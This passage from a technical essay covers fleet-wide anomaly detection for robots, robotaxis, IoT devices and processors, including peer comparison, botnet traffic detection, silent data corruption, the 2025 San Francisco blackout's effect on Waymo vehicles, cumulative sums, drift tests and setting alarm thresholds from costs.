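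The comparison was fair because the drivetrains ran at the same speed, but it was useless at 1,500 rpm under load. The researchers suggest that the controller weakens the motor's magnetic field at high speed, and that this removes the fault's effect on the current. An operator therefore has to compare units under conditions that are the same for all of them and that also make a fault show. For a home robot, data from climbing onto a rug may reveal more about its motors than an hour of data from smooth tiles.

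One drivetrain in the vibration tests had the wrong acceleration settings, and the researchers left it out of those results. In a deployed fleet, possibly nobody would have known about the settings. A comparison with its peers would have flagged the machine, and a technician inspecting the motor would have found no fault in it.

The experiments did not test the assumption that surroundings are similar, since all ten machines stood in one laboratory. Home robots' surroundings vary greatly. Grouping the robots by environment before comparing them would help, but each unit would have to report enough about where it is.

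### Fitting one model to the whole population

Robotaxis rarely do the same thing at the same time, so comparing their raw readings is often unfair. Ohlsson, Chen and colleagues (2013), in *Scalable Anomaly Detection in Large Homogenous Populations*, instead compare how each unit responds to its conditions. They describe unit i at time t with a linear model:

yᵢ(t) = φᵢ(t)·θᵢ + eᵢ(t)

For a robotaxi, y could be the energy used on a trip and φ a list of conditions such as distance, height climbed and outside temperature. The parameters θ give the effect of each condition on energy use, and e is random noise. Healthy vehicles should share the same θ even if they never drive the same route. A vehicle with a dragging brake uses more energy per kilometre, so its θ differs from theirs.

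The direct way to find such units is to try every possible set of suspects. To find three among 200 aircraft, engineers would have to fit one model to the other 197 and separate models to the three, then repeat this for all 1,313,400 combinations. Ohlsson and colleagues replace the search with a single problem, which is to choose a shared θ and all the individual θᵢ so as to minimise

Σᵢ Σₜ [yᵢ(t) − φᵢ(t)·θᵢ]² + λ Σᵢ ‖θᵢ − θ‖

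The first part adds up the prediction errors. The second adds a penalty for every unit whose parameters differ from the shared ones, and λ sets the size of the penalty. Every unit gets its own parameters when λ is zero, and none does when λ is large enough. In between, the units whose data the shared model fits worst keep their own parameters. Most of the others get exactly the shared values, because the penalty uses the distance between the parameters and not its square. An earlier method squared the distance, which left every aircraft slightly different from the rest, so someone had to choose a second threshold.

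The researchers tested the method on simulated data from 200 aircraft over 500 flights, and it identified all three abnormal aircraft. The test was easy because they set λ to pick out three aircraft, a number an operator would not know, and because they made the abnormal aircraft very different from the rest. One parameter averaged 3.5 in the abnormal aircraft, compared with 0.8 in healthy ones, where its standard deviation was 0.2. When the number of faulty units is unknown, they recommend standard statistical criteria for choosing between simpler and more complex models.

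The calculation can be spread over the fleet. Each unit's computer handles 8 unknowns, compared with 804 for a central computer, and shares its parameter estimates but not its data. In the simulation, the units reached almost the same answer as the central calculation after 15 rounds of messages.

The method can't detect an abnormal response to conditions that only one unit has encountered. If only one robotaxi has driven in snow, the operator can't tell whether its energy use in snow is abnormal. The model also has to include the conditions that affect the response. If it leaves out hills, a healthy vehicle in a hilly district will seem to need its own parameters.

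### Choosing a cohort

Both methods depend on which units the operator chooses to compare. *DÏoT* (Nguyen, Marchal and colleagues, 2018) provides some evidence of how much this matters for household devices. It describes a system that learns the normal network traffic of each type of device and raises an alarm when a device departs from it. With a separate model for each type, the system raised no false alarms during a week with 14 devices in real homes. A single model trained on all the types together wrongly flagged 0.67 per cent of normal traffic, or about eight false alarms a day, though it detected slightly more attacks (97.2 per cent compared with 95.6 per cent).

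Devices of the same type can also differ for harmless reasons. *CADeSH* (Meidan, Avraham and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a streaming device, whose traffic depends on whether its owner uses several services and changes channels by voice or uses one service and a remote control. Motion sensors send more alerts during holidays, when families are at home.

Splitting the fleet into smaller cohorts makes each comparison fairer but leaves each unit with fewer peers. Suppose an operator has 10,000 home robots and divides them by four models, five software versions, five kinds of floor and ten regions. That makes 1,000 cohorts with an average of ten robots each, and many will have only one or two. A mean estimated from ten robots also has ten times the standard error of one estimated from 1,000.

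An operator has several ways to keep a comparison fair without running out of peers. The operator can set a minimum cohort size, perhaps 30 units, and stop splitting by the least important factor when a cohort falls below it. A population model keeps all units in one group and adjusts for their differences. Hendrickx and colleagues suggest adding recent measurements that other machines made in similar conditions. A week of nightly readings from ten robots gives 70 values to compare against, though these are less informative than readings from 70 robots because a robot's readings on different nights tend to be alike.

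Operators can also let software form the groups. Nguyen and colleagues clustered 33 devices into 23 types by their traffic. A door sensor, a motion sensor, a siren, a smart plug and a water sensor from one manufacturer fell into a single type because they communicated in nearly the same way. Automatic grouping saves manual labelling, but it is risky if it uses the same measurement as the fault detection. If software groups robots by motor current, those with failing motors may form their own group, in which each of them looks normal. Grouping by things that a fault cannot change, such as the robot's model or the kind of floor it works on, is safer.

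Comparing robots on different software versions can cause false alarms, because an update may legitimately change a reading. But comparing only robots on the same version hides a fault that the update caused, so an operator needs to make both comparisons.

### Hijacked units and their network traffic

An attacker who takes over a camera or a home robot may leave it working as usual while using it to attack other computers. The device's temperature and battery readings can stay normal, but its network traffic changes. Much of the early work on detecting this followed Mirai, malware that infected cameras, routers and similar devices and used them to flood websites with traffic.

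In *N-BaIoT*, Meidan, Bohadana and colleagues (2018) recorded the normal traffic of nine devices, including doorbells, a thermostat and security cameras, and then infected them with two botnet programs, Mirai and BASHLITE. For each packet, they calculated 115 statistics about the size, number and timing of recent packets, over periods from a tenth of a second to a minute. They trained a separate autoencoder for each device, a neural network that compresses its input and then reconstructs it. An autoencoder trained only on normal traffic reconstructs unfamiliar traffic badly, so a large error suggests that the device's traffic has changed.

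When the software classified each packet alone, it wrongly flagged between 5 and 7 per cent of normal traffic. The researchers therefore took a majority vote over 20 to 82 packets, depending on the device. With voting, the method detected every attack, in 0.17 seconds on average, and wrongly flagged 0.7 per cent of normal traffic. A baby monitor with two-way audio and sensors for motion, sound, light, temperature and humidity had the highest false-alarm rate. The researchers suspect that devices with more functions are harder to model. If so, a talking toy or a home robot will cause more false alarms than a thermostat.

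N-BaIoT compares each device with its own past, so a device hijacked before recording began would have an abnormal baseline. DÏoT avoids much of this problem by combining models trained in many homes. A gateway in each home trains a model on local traffic and sends only the model's updated parameters to a central server. The server averages the parameters, giving more weight to homes with more data, and sends the average back to the gateways.

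DÏoT converts each packet into a symbol based on its direction, length, timing and four other features, and a neural network estimates how probable each symbol is given the previous 20. A packet with a probability below 1 per cent counts as abnormal, and the gateway raises an alarm when more than half of 250 consecutive packets are abnormal. In tests on five devices infected with Mirai, the system detected attacks in about a quarter of a second on average. Malware waiting for instructions sent only one packet every 20 seconds, and DÏoT detected it in just a third of cases, after more than an hour on average. The week without false alarms on 14 devices is also too short a trial to predict how many false alarms a fleet of thousands would produce.

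CADeSH makes the most direct use of peers. If a device contacts an unfamiliar internet address, the software checks whether identical devices have recently contacted it. An autoencoder separates common traffic from rare traffic, and a clustering step then separates rare patterns already seen on other devices from new ones. In the 2023 study, Meidan and colleagues used 21 days of traffic from eight identical devices on different networks. They trained the software on the devices outside their laboratory and tested it on the one inside, which they attacked. It reached an F1 score of 0.93 and wrongly flagged 1.4 per cent of normal traffic. The peer check can miss an attack in which a tampered update makes every device contact the same malicious server, because that address will soon look normal.

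Later researchers have reused the 2018 recordings. *Detecting Compromised IoT Devices Using Autoencoders with Sequential Hypothesis Testing* (2024) compares its method with N-BaIoT's on seven of the original nine devices. Using the same data makes the comparison fair, but performance on traffic from doorbells and webcams is weak evidence of how either method would perform on a robot that streams video or a phone that runs a language model.

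### Processors that give wrong answers

A processor can make arithmetic errors without recording any fault, which engineers call silent data corruption. *Silent Data Corruptions at Scale* (Dixit, Pendharkar and colleagues, 2021) describes a case at Facebook, now Meta, in which files went missing from a database. The software calculated each file's size before decompressing it. For some files it wrongly got zero, so it skipped them as empty.

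Engineers recorded every step on every machine and traced the problem to a single computer whose system logs showed no errors. One of its processor cores, core 59, made mistakes with particular numbers. It correctly calculated the whole-number part of 1.1⁵² as 142, but gave 0 instead of 156 for 1.1⁵³. It made the same mistake every time. The engineers reduced 430,000 lines of machine-level code to a 60-line test that reproduced the fault, and used it to find other computers with the same defect.

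Faulty processors are rare, but a large fleet will contain some. Facebook tested hundreds of thousands of machines over more than 18 months and found hundreds of faulty processors, a rate on the order of one in a thousand. A faulty processor may do almost every calculation correctly, so anyone watching a single machine would have little reason to suspect it. Engineers can find the errors by running the same calculation on many machines and looking for one that gives a different answer, or by checking each machine's result against a known answer.

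Testing can take machines away from their work. Dixit and colleagues describe testing computers that are already out of service for maintenance, taking computers out of service for testing on a schedule, such as every 15 days, and running very small tests alongside normal work. They recommend randomised inputs, because the defective core 59 would have passed a test that happened to use 1.1⁵².

*SiliFuzz* (2021) describes a Google system that generates such tests automatically. The system uses a processor simulator to search for varied sequences of instructions, then runs them on the cores of many real machines and compares the results. The paper distinguishes electrical defects, which affect one or a few chips, from logic bugs, which are part of the design. Comparing identical chips can reveal an electrical defect, but not a logic bug that makes them all give the same wrong answer. To catch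 that kind of bug, engineers need a different design of chip or a known correct result to compare against. *ITHICA* (2026) proposes checking instructions within a running program and cites a 2026 study of silent corruption in a large fleet.

These findings come from data centres, but home robots and phones also depend on processors. An arithmetic error in one of these processors could make the device's model misidentify an object while its heartbeat and temperature stay normal. To check for such errors, an operator could have each robot run its model on the same stored images while it charges and send back a short code calculated from the outputs. Robots with the same chip and software should return the same code if the program adds no randomness and does its calculations in a fixed order. Different chips may round numbers differently, so the operator would have to compare only robots with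 the same chip or allow small differences in the outputs.

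## Detecting a change that affects many units at once

Comparing units with one another does not reveal a change that shifts them all by the same amount. Suppose a blackout adds ten requests for help to each robotaxi's count in the earlier example. The median rises from 3 to 13, but every vehicle is as far from the median as before. The vehicle that now makes 29 requests still scores 10.8, and the other nine still look healthy.

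The reason is easy to see in a simple model. Let the reading of unit i at time t be

yᵢ(t) = bᵢ + c(t) + eᵢ(t)

where bᵢ is the unit's usual level, c(t) is a change common to all n units, and eᵢ(t) is random noise. Subtracting the fleet's average removes c(t) from every reading. Adding the readings together keeps it, because the total contains n × c(t), while the noise in the total grows only with √n if the units' noise is independent. In a fleet of 900 units, a common change is therefore 30 times as large, relative to the noise, as it is in one unit's readings.

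The operator still has to know what the total should be, either from the fleet's past data or from an outside reference such as a weather forecast or a power company's outage reports.

### The San Francisco blackout

On 20 December 2025, an outage cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco and put out many of its traffic lights. Waymo (2026) described the effect on its robotaxis in a 30 January filing to the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates the state's robotaxi passenger services. Between noon and 11 pm, 829 Waymo vehicles spent time in the affected area.

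The first signs of dark traffic lights came at noon, and for several hours the vehicles handled them without notable trouble. At about 3 pm Waymo began calling some vehicles back, but only because its own facilities had lost power. At about 5 pm, requests from vehicles to confirm that it was safe to cross a dark junction began to rise far above normal. Vehicles wait for a reply to these requests, and replies now took longer, so some vehicles stood at junctions and added to the congestion. Waymo suspended the service at about 5:55 pm and hurried to park its vehicles or return them to the depot. It resumed service the next day except where the power was still out.

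No vehicle had to be faulty for this to happen. Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving vehicle safety, told Fortune (2025) that he saw an "operational management failure" and no apparent software failure in the cars. In its first account, Waymo wrote that its vehicles had crossed more than 7,000 dark signals, and that the rules for requesting confirmation dated from its early deployment. The trouble arose because hundreds of vehicles sent the same request to a limited staff, and it was visible only in the total number of requests.

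During those eleven hours, the fleet recorded 1,593 stops in the area that lasted at least 120 seconds and in which a vehicle could not proceed without outside help, an average of 1.9 per vehicle. SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, mistook stops for vehicles when it wrote that over 1,500 robotaxis had stalled. According to Waymo, the vehicle drove on by itself after over 96 per cent of the stops, and people had to retrieve it after the rest. That percentage does not account for how long the stops lasted, so a vehicle that blocked a junction for half an hour and then drove away would count among the 96 per cent. The total may also overstate the blackout's effect, because it includes stops for ordinary reasons such as a congested merge. Waymo gave no figure for a normal Saturday.

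San Francisco made that comparison with its own records. *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), also filed on behalf of the city's fire, police and emergency departments, lists 42 separate incidents involving autonomous vehicles between 2 pm and midnight. The agency found six on the previous Saturday. Emergency calls of all kinds rose by about 40 per cent that day, so some of the increase may come from people being more willing to report things, but that can hardly explain a sevenfold rise.

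The two filings differ most on the harm to emergency services. Waymo knew of two vehicles that first responders had moved by hand. The city documented at least four such incidents, and believes the true number is much higher because its staff put emergency work before paperwork. In January, a Waymo representative told the commission that stalled vehicles had obstructed first responders in a "small number of instances", according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026). SFMTA describes three such cases from the fire department's records. At 2:20 pm, the first crew to reach the burning substation had to move a Waymo vehicle before more units could get through. An ambulance dispatched at 5:14 pm encountered a disabled vehicle and arrived 40 minutes late. Another vehicle blocked a fire crew on its way to a working fire. Three cases are few beside 1,593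 stops, but a count of stops doesn't distinguish those that delayed emergency crews from the rest.

The accounts also disagree about when the trouble began and ended. Waymo dates the surge to 5 pm, but city dispatchers began calling its hotline for first responders at about 3 pm. They made 31 calls by 8 pm and spent most of the time on hold. The city received the most incident reports between 6 and 8 pm, after Waymo had suspended the service, because a suspension stops new trips but doesn't clear vehicles already on the road. Yet at 8:24 pm Waymo's chief executive texted the mayor that the places he had named "cleared before 7", according to Mass Transit's *Inside Daniel Lurie's handling of Waymo crisis during S.F. power outages* (2026). The time and place of each stop would help settle this, but Waymo treats them as confidential.

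CBS News' *Waymo execs testify at San Francisco City Hall* gives a different cause, reporting that the vehicles lost contact with their base when the 5G mobile network failed. Waymo's filing mentions no such loss, and a surge of requests is hard to reconcile with it, because a vehicle without a connection can't send a request. If the network had failed everywhere, the number of requests would have fallen. A monitor should therefore raise an alarm for an unexpected fall in requests as well as a rise, and count heartbeats alongside requests.

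### The alert that Waymo added

By the time of its January filing, Waymo had set up internal alerts for sudden increases in requests about traffic signals that are not working, but it did not publish the threshold that triggers them. Staff can now also mark a region as blacked out, which gives the vehicles there more context and reduces their requests. In March, a Waymo director told a city hearing that vehicles in such an outage no longer need to contact remote assistance at dark lights, according to ABC7 News' *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*.

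An alert on requests would have given little warning in December. The ambulance set out 14 minutes after the surge began, so even an alarm ten minutes in would have left only four minutes to clear its route. If Waymo makes its vehicles more decisive at junctions with dark signals, each one will produce fewer requests, and the alert will go off later or not at all.

A count of the dark signals themselves would not have this weakness. Vehicles already have to recognise a dark signal to treat it as a four-way stop, and they probably meet few on a normal day. The first signals were out at noon, so the count might have risen hours before the requests did. The city's calls to the hotline were another early sign, but a less clear one, because dispatchers had also made five calls in four hours on 8 June that year, when the city had activated its emergency operations centre.

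### Small rises and cumulative sums

A sudden surge in requests is easy to detect by counting them, but a smaller rise that lasts is harder. In an invented example, a fleet averages 60 requests every ten minutes. If requests arrive independently and at a constant average rate, the count follows a Poisson distribution, whose variance equals its mean, so the standard deviation is √60, or about 7.75. An alarm limit three standard deviations above the mean is then about 83. If a minor fault raises the count by a third, to 80, and keeps it there, the alarm never goes off, however long the fault lasts.

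A cumulative sum, often shortened to CUSUM, adds up the excess from one interval to the next:

S(t) = max{0, S(t − 1) + x(t) − μ − k}

Here x(t) is the count in interval t, μ is the baseline of 60, and k is an allowance that keeps ordinary variation from making the sum grow. S starts at zero and cannot fall below it, so low counts in quiet periods do not offset later increases. The alarm goes off when S exceeds a limit h. With an allowance of 10 and a limit of 40, each interval with 80 requests adds 80 − 60 − 10 = 10 to S.

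| Interval | Requests | Single limit of 83 | Cumulative sum | Limit of 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80 | silent | 10 | silent |
| 2 | 80 | silent | 20 | silent |
| 3 | 80 | silent | 30 | silent |
| 4 | 80 | silent | 40 | silent |
| 5 | 80 | silent | 50 | alarm |

The alarm comes after 50 minutes. If the count had doubled to 120, the sum would have reached 50 in the first interval, and the single limit would have detected the change just as fast.

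The constant count of 80 in this example understates how well the single limit performs. Real counts vary, and if they averaged 80, about a third would exceed 83 by chance. The single limit would then usually raise an alarm before the cumulative sum does, after about three intervals on average. But it would also raise about two false alarms a week in normal operation, whereas false alarms from this cumulative sum would be years apart.

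Cumulative sums detect smaller rises sooner than a single limit does. Engineers usually set the allowance to half the rise they want to detect, so they would choose 5 to detect a rise of 10, to an average of 70. With the same limit of 40, the cumulative sum would detect that rise after about nine intervals on average, while the single limit would take about eighteen. The cumulative sum would also raise a false alarm only about once every three weeks. These figures are approximate and hold only if the counts follow a Poisson distribution.

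### Why one vehicle's count would not reveal it

Suppose a fleet of 800 vehicles normally makes 60 requests every ten minutes, and the rate rises to 80. The average for each vehicle rises from 0.45 to 0.6 requests an hour. The chance that a vehicle makes no requests in a given hour falls from 64 to 55 per cent, so most vehicles still make none.

The operator would have to watch one vehicle for 180 hours, more than a week of driving day and night, before its extra requests reached three standard deviations (0.15n = 3√(0.45n), where n is the number of hours). The same calculation for the whole fleet gives 13.5 minutes. Ranking the vehicles against each other would not reveal the change, because their request rates would all have risen together.

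An operator can also miss the change by counting too widely. If vehicles in other cities make another 120 requests every ten minutes, the total rises from 180 to 200, which is 1.5 standard deviations, compared with 2.6 for the affected city alone. Counting by type of request makes the change much easier to detect. If all 20 extra requests concern dark signals, and the city normally produces four of those every ten minutes, the count for that type rises by ten standard deviations. Waymo's alert uses a narrow count of this kind. Such a count works only for causes that someone has thought of, so the operator also needs the broad total.

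### When requests come in clusters

Requests for help are correlated across vehicles. For example, four vehicles may reach the same broken signal within a minute and all request help. Suppose the 60 requests come from an average of 15 independent events, each producing four requests. The average is still 60, but the variance is 4² × 15 = 240 instead of 60, and the standard deviation is 15.5.

The limit of 83 is now much too low. The count exceeds it whenever there are at least 21 events, which happens in about 8 per cent of intervals when nothing is wrong and causes about twelve false alarms a day. The cumulative sum would also raise a false alarm about once a day.

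Operators can check for clustering by dividing the variance of past counts by their mean. Poisson counts give a ratio of about 1, and this example gives 4. Multiplying the Poisson standard deviation by the square root of the ratio, which is 2 here, raises the three-standard-deviation limit to 106, but this makes a rise to 80 harder to detect. Where locations are available, it is better to count events instead of requests, treating all requests from one junction within a few minutes as one event. The number of requests per event is worth tracking separately because it shows how many vehicles a single broken signal holds up.

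### Tests for drift

An operator can count events such as requests and stops, but a change in a model's inputs, called feature drift, may not cause any event. To detect it, the operator has to compare two distributions, such as the brightness of home robots' camera images last month and this month.

The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test does this with a single number. Let F₁(x) be the share of last month's images with a brightness of x or less, and F₂(x) the same share for this month. The test finds the largest gap between them:

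D = max over x of |F₁(x) − F₂(x)|

If 30 per cent of last month's images and 42 per cent of this month's were darker than some level, and the gap is no wider at any other level, then D is 0.12. With n images from one month and m from the other, a gap is statistically significant at the usual 5 per cent level if

D > 1.36 × √[(n + m) ÷ (n × m)]

With 100 images from each month, this limit is 0.19, so a D of 0.12 could easily be chance. With 1,000 from each, the limit is 0.06, and the same D counts as drift. With a million from each, which 10,000 robots could supply by reporting on 100 images apiece, the limit is 0.002. The test would then flag a change of 0.2 percentage points, which is too small to matter. The test also assumes that the images are independent. A robot photographs the same rooms every day, so a million images from 10,000 flats contain much less information than a million independent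 images would. Comparing one average per robot would be a fairer test.

Operators who want a measure of size often use the population stability index. They sort the values into bins, and for each bin j compare the old share pⱼ with the new share qⱼ:

PSI = Σⱼ (qⱼ − pⱼ) × ln(qⱼ ÷ pⱼ)

| Brightness | Last month | This month | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dark | 30% | 42% | 0.040 |
| Medium | 50% | 45% | 0.005 |
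| Bright | 20% | 13% | 0.030 |
| Total | 100% | 100% | 0.076 |

By a convention from credit scoring, an index below 0.1 means little change, 0.1 to 0.25 a moderate change and anything higher a large one. These cut-offs do not adjust for sample size. With ten bins and only 100 images from each month, chance alone would produce an average index of about 0.18. The formula is undefined when a bin is empty, so operators merge small bins or add a small constant to each bin. The index also depends on where the bin boundaries are.

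The same index can measure *prediction drift*, a change in the distribution of a model's outputs. When the share of objects that the home robots identified as cables rose from 5 to 20 per cent, the index for cables against everything else was 0.23. Under the convention, that is a moderate change, even though the share quadrupled.

### Drift without lost accuracy

In *From Tea Leaves to System Maps*, a survey of research on monitoring machine-learning models, Leest, Raibulet and colleagues (2025) warn that some shifts are harmless and that some failures produce no detectable shift. The brightness figures show how both can be true. A model's overall accuracy is the average of its accuracy in each bin, weighted by the share of images in that bin. If the robots' model is right 95 per cent of the time at every brightness, darker rooms don't change its accuracy. If it is right 88 per cent of the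 time in the dark and 96 per cent otherwise, its accuracy falls from 93.6 to 92.6 per cent. If it works best in the dark, its accuracy rises. D is 0.12 and the index is 0.076 in all three cases.

Concept drift can instead lower accuracy while both tests on the inputs return zero. This happens to the scam filter on a phone if fraudsters copy honest wording but the overall mix of messages stays the same.

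A drift alarm also does not identify the cause. Leest and colleagues give the example of a website that predicts which customers will leave, where page visits by younger users suddenly drop. If a marketing campaign aimed at older shoppers has temporarily skewed the traffic, the engineers should wait. If a competitor's sale has changed how younger people behave, the model needs retraining. If someone has changed the format of the data without telling anyone, the fault is in the software that feeds the model. The alarm is the same in all three cases, so the engineers need records from outside the model to tell them apart, such as the dates of campaigns and the error logs of the data software.

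A fleet operator who sees darker images must similarly work out whether the cause is winter or an update that changed the camera's exposure. The operator can use version numbers to find robots that have not yet received the update. If their images show the same darkening, the update is probably not the cause. Staff can then check a sample of images by hand to see whether accuracy has fallen, with extra images from the dark bin because that bin grew.

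Leest and colleagues also report that two-sample tests, such as Kolmogorov–Smirnov, raise too many alarms when engineers set thresholds without knowing the domain. They are equally wary of averages over all the data, because failures often occur in a small subset. For example, if a model fails only on black cables on dark floors, a fleet-wide average would barely change.

### Daily cycles and holidays

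All these methods need a baseline, and a fleet's normal level is rarely constant. Suppose requests average 60 every ten minutes over a day but range from 20 at 4 am to 110 at 6 pm. A fixed limit of 83 would raise an alarm every evening, but requests could quadruple at 4 am without reaching it.

The simplest correction is to compare each hour with the same hour of the same weekday in earlier weeks, as San Francisco did when it compared one Saturday with another. This leaves few values for each comparison, since an operator with eight weeks of history has only eight past values for each of the 168 hours of the week. The city used just one earlier Saturday, which had six incidents, and a count of six is compatible with a true average anywhere from about 2 to 13. The 42 incidents during the blackout are far outside that range, so the comparison is good enough in that case, but it would not have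 been enough to judge a Saturday with 12.

Holidays match neither the week before nor the usual weekday pattern, and the last comparable day may be a year earlier, when the fleet was a different size. Waymo had more than 2,500 vehicles in December 2025, according to the Cyprus Mail, and 4,488 the following November. At the same rate of trouble per vehicle, requests would have risen by up to 80 per cent. Operators can correct for this by dividing requests by hours driven or trips completed. But if vehicles are stuck at junctions, they complete fewer trips, so requests per trip rise even if the number of requests does not. That rise may be a useful alarm, but it doesn't show that requests have increased.

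### Slow change and the self-updating baseline

Many monitors update their baseline automatically so that staff don't have to. A common rule moves the baseline B a fixed fraction α of the way towards each new value:

B(t) = B(t − 1) + α × [x(t) − B(t − 1)]

A baseline that keeps updating copes well with growth and changing seasons, but it also absorbs any fault that grows slowly enough. Suppose the fleet's requests start at an average of 60 every ten minutes and rise by 0.5 a day because the model is gradually getting worse, and the baseline updates once a day with α = 0.1. The gap between the new value and the baseline grows at first, then levels off at 0.5 ÷ 0.1 = 5. After 100 days, requests have nearly doubled to 110 every ten minutes, but the baseline has risen to 105, and a gap of 5 is well within ordinary variation.

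With the baseline fixed at 60, the average would have passed the single limit of 83 on day 47. The cumulative sum with an allowance of 10 would have raised an alarm by day 21, soon after the average passed 70. An operator therefore benefits from keeping two baselines, a moving one to catch sudden changes and one fixed at the level recorded after the last release that staff examined and approved, and from comparing them every month. Staff will sometimes have good reason to reset the fixed baseline, such as expansion to a new city, and they should record that reason. Leest and colleagues found that engineers often document monitoring decisions only in chat messages or personal notes, where the next person is unlikely to find them.

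A short, severe incident can also distort a moving baseline. If seven Saturdays had 60 requests in a given interval and a blackout produced 600 on the eighth, the average used for the ninth is 127.5, and a real problem that day could go unnoticed. Using the median instead keeps the baseline at 60. The operator can also stop updating the baseline while an alarm is active.

### References from outside the fleet

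Some outside references, such as weather forecasts, are available before the fleet's own signals change. On Monday 23 November 2026, Waymo stopped its service in the San Francisco Bay Area at 4 am because forecasters expected heavy rain and flooding. The Los Angeles Times' *Waymo pauses service ahead of San Francisco storms* (2026) reported that several of its taxis had stalled in heavy rain the week before, which had forced the company to halt service for a day. Because Waymo did not wait for vehicles to stall this time, nobody can learn from the pause how many would have stalled.

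Outside references can also mislead. The power company's estimates of when it would restore electricity were too optimistic, according to The Voice of San Francisco's report on the March hearing about the blackout. An operator who relies on such an estimate may keep vehicles on the road, expecting the traffic signals to come back on soon, so the fleet's own count of dark signals has to be able to take precedence over the estimate.

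## Setting alarm thresholds and testing the monitor

Suppose an operator tests 10,000 home robots every hour, and the test wrongly flags a healthy robot 0.1 per cent of the time. That makes 240,000 tests and about 240 false alarms a day. If five robots really fail that day and the monitor detects 90 per cent of such failures, it raises 4.5 true alarms on average. Its precision is therefore 4.5 ÷ (4.5 + 240), or about 1.8 per cent.

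The test raises a false alarm on one healthy reading in a thousand, but there are about 48,000 healthy readings for every failure. At ten minutes per alarm, staff would spend 40 hours a day on false alarms. For half the alarms to be true, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.002 per cent, roughly a fiftieth of its current level.

Computer-security staff have the same problem. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026) cites one large operation in which only about 0.01 per cent of daily alerts were linked to a real attack. *Cutting the Fuse* (2025) reports that a typical company may receive over 17,000 alerts a week and consider a little over half of them false. The two proportions probably measure different things, because an alert can correctly report unusual activity that turns out not to be an attack.

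*Employing Eye Trackers to Reduce Nuisance Alarms* distinguishes false alarms from nuisance alarms, which are annoying because they go off regardless of context. A robotaxi braking hard near a street parade would set off a nuisance alarm, because the reading is correct but the car doesn't need a repair. Staff should record the two types separately, since a better sensor may prevent a false alarm, but the monitor would need information about the parade to prevent the nuisance alarm.

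### Ways to reduce false alarms

One remedy is to wait for several abnormal readings in a row, as Hendrickx and colleagues did with their motors. If errors in successive tests were independent, requiring two in a row would cut the 240 false alarms a day to about one every four days, since 240,000 × 0.001² = 0.24.

But errors tend to repeat. A robot that seems faulty because it is on a thick rug will often still be on it an hour later. Suppose half of all false readings are followed directly by another. The 240 false readings then come in about 120 runs. About 60 of these runs contain at least two readings, and seven or eight contain at least five.

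Waiting for a fault to persist before raising an alarm also delays true alarms. Google's *Alerting on SLOs*, a guide to monitoring online services, advises against such rules. If errors must persist for an hour, a total outage triggers the alarm no sooner than a failure of 0.2 per cent of requests. An intermittent fault may never trigger it, because each good reading resets the timer. Google's *How to alert on SLOs* recommends tracking how fast a service uses up its error budget, the amount of failure the operator will tolerate over a period. A home robot might have a budget of ten failed dockings a month, with an alarm if it uses three in a day.

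Another remedy is to control the false discovery rate, the expected share of flagged units that are healthy. Yoav Benjamini and Yosef Hochberg published the usual procedure in 1995. It uses each unit's p-value, the probability that a healthy unit would give a reading at least as extreme. The software ranks the m units from the smallest p-value to the largest. It then finds the largest rank k at which the p-value is no more than q × k ÷ m, where q is the false discovery rate the operator will accept, and flags the units at ranks 1 to k.

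With ten robots and q = 0.10, the calculation might look like this:

| Rank | p-value | Limit | Within limit? | Flagged? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.002 | 0.01 | yes | yes |
| 2 | 0.015 | 0.02 | yes | yes |
| 3 | 0.034 | 0.03 | no | yes |
| 4 | 0.037 | 0.04 | yes | yes |
| 5 | 0.080 | 0.05 | no | no |
| 6 to 10 | 0.31 to 0.91 | 0.06 to 0.10 | no | no |

The software flags the third robot even though its p-value is above its limit, because the fourth robot's p-value is within its own limit. A fixed limit of 0.10 would also have flagged the fifth robot. The stricter Bonferroni correction, which divides 0.10 by the number of robots, would have flagged only the first.

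In a fleet of 10,000, the software can flag exactly five robots only if the fifth-smallest p-value is 0.00005 or less. An operator would need about 20,000 readings from healthy robots to estimate so small a probability directly, and faults with milder symptoms would go undetected. The guarantee also applies to each run separately. In an hour when every robot is healthy, there is a 10 per cent chance of at least one false flag if the readings are independent. With hourly runs, two or three hours a day could contain a false flag. This is far better than 240 false alarms, but if only five robots fail, more than 10 per cent of the day's flags may be false.

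A second signal can remove many false alarms if its errors have different causes. Suppose the operator checks the docking record of every flagged robot, which confirms 90 per cent of the real faults but also 5 per cent of the false alarms. About 4 true alarms and 12 false ones remain, so precision rises from 1.8 to 25 per cent, but the operator misses about one more fault every two days. The improvement would be smaller if thick rugs both raised the motor current and interfered with docking.

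Operators can also rank units for inspection instead of raising alarms. If technicians have time for 20 robots a day, they inspect the 20 with the highest scores. This fixes the workload, but they inspect 20 robots even when none is faulty, and if an update breaks 300, at least 280 have to wait. Ranking is also a poor way to find urgent faults. It depends on how well the score identifies faulty units, and *Cutting the Fuse* warns that tools for ranking security alerts struggle with attackers who use a system's own legitimate commands. A robot whose fault looks ordinary could similarly stay near the bottom of the list for months.

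### Setting a threshold from costs

Let p be the probability that a unit is faulty, given its readings. Let F be the cost of a false alarm and M the extra cost of missing a fault. Raising an alarm costs (1 − p) × F on average, and staying silent costs p × M. The alarm is the cheaper choice when

p > F ÷ (F + M)

The truck maker Scania published data on failures in its trucks' air-pressure systems, along with a cost for each kind of error. *A Cost-Sensitive Transformer Model for Prognostics Under Highly Imbalanced Industrial Data* (2024) gives these costs as $10 for a false alarm and $500 for a missed fault, which puts the threshold at 10 ÷ 510, or about 2 per cent. At these costs, the home-robot monitor with a precision of 1.8 per cent would nearly break even. Its false alarms would cost $2,400 a day, and the faults it caught would have cost $2,250 if missed. Low precision is acceptable when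 a false alarm costs far less than a missed fault.

Scania's later dataset on an unnamed truck part, *SCANIA Component X Dataset* (2024), also assigns a cost to late warnings. It sorts trucks into five classes, from 0 (no failure expected) to 4 (failure imminent). A false alarm for a class 0 truck costs 7 to 10 units, depending on how urgent the alarm is. Treating a truck as class 0 costs 200 if it is in class 1 and 500 if it is in class 4. Suppose a truck has a 97 per cent chance of being in class 0 and a 3 per cent chance of being in class 4. Treating it as healthy costs 0.03 × 500 = 15 on average, while treating it as about to fail costs 0.97 × 10 = 9.7, so the operator should call it in despite the 97 per cent chance that it is healthy.

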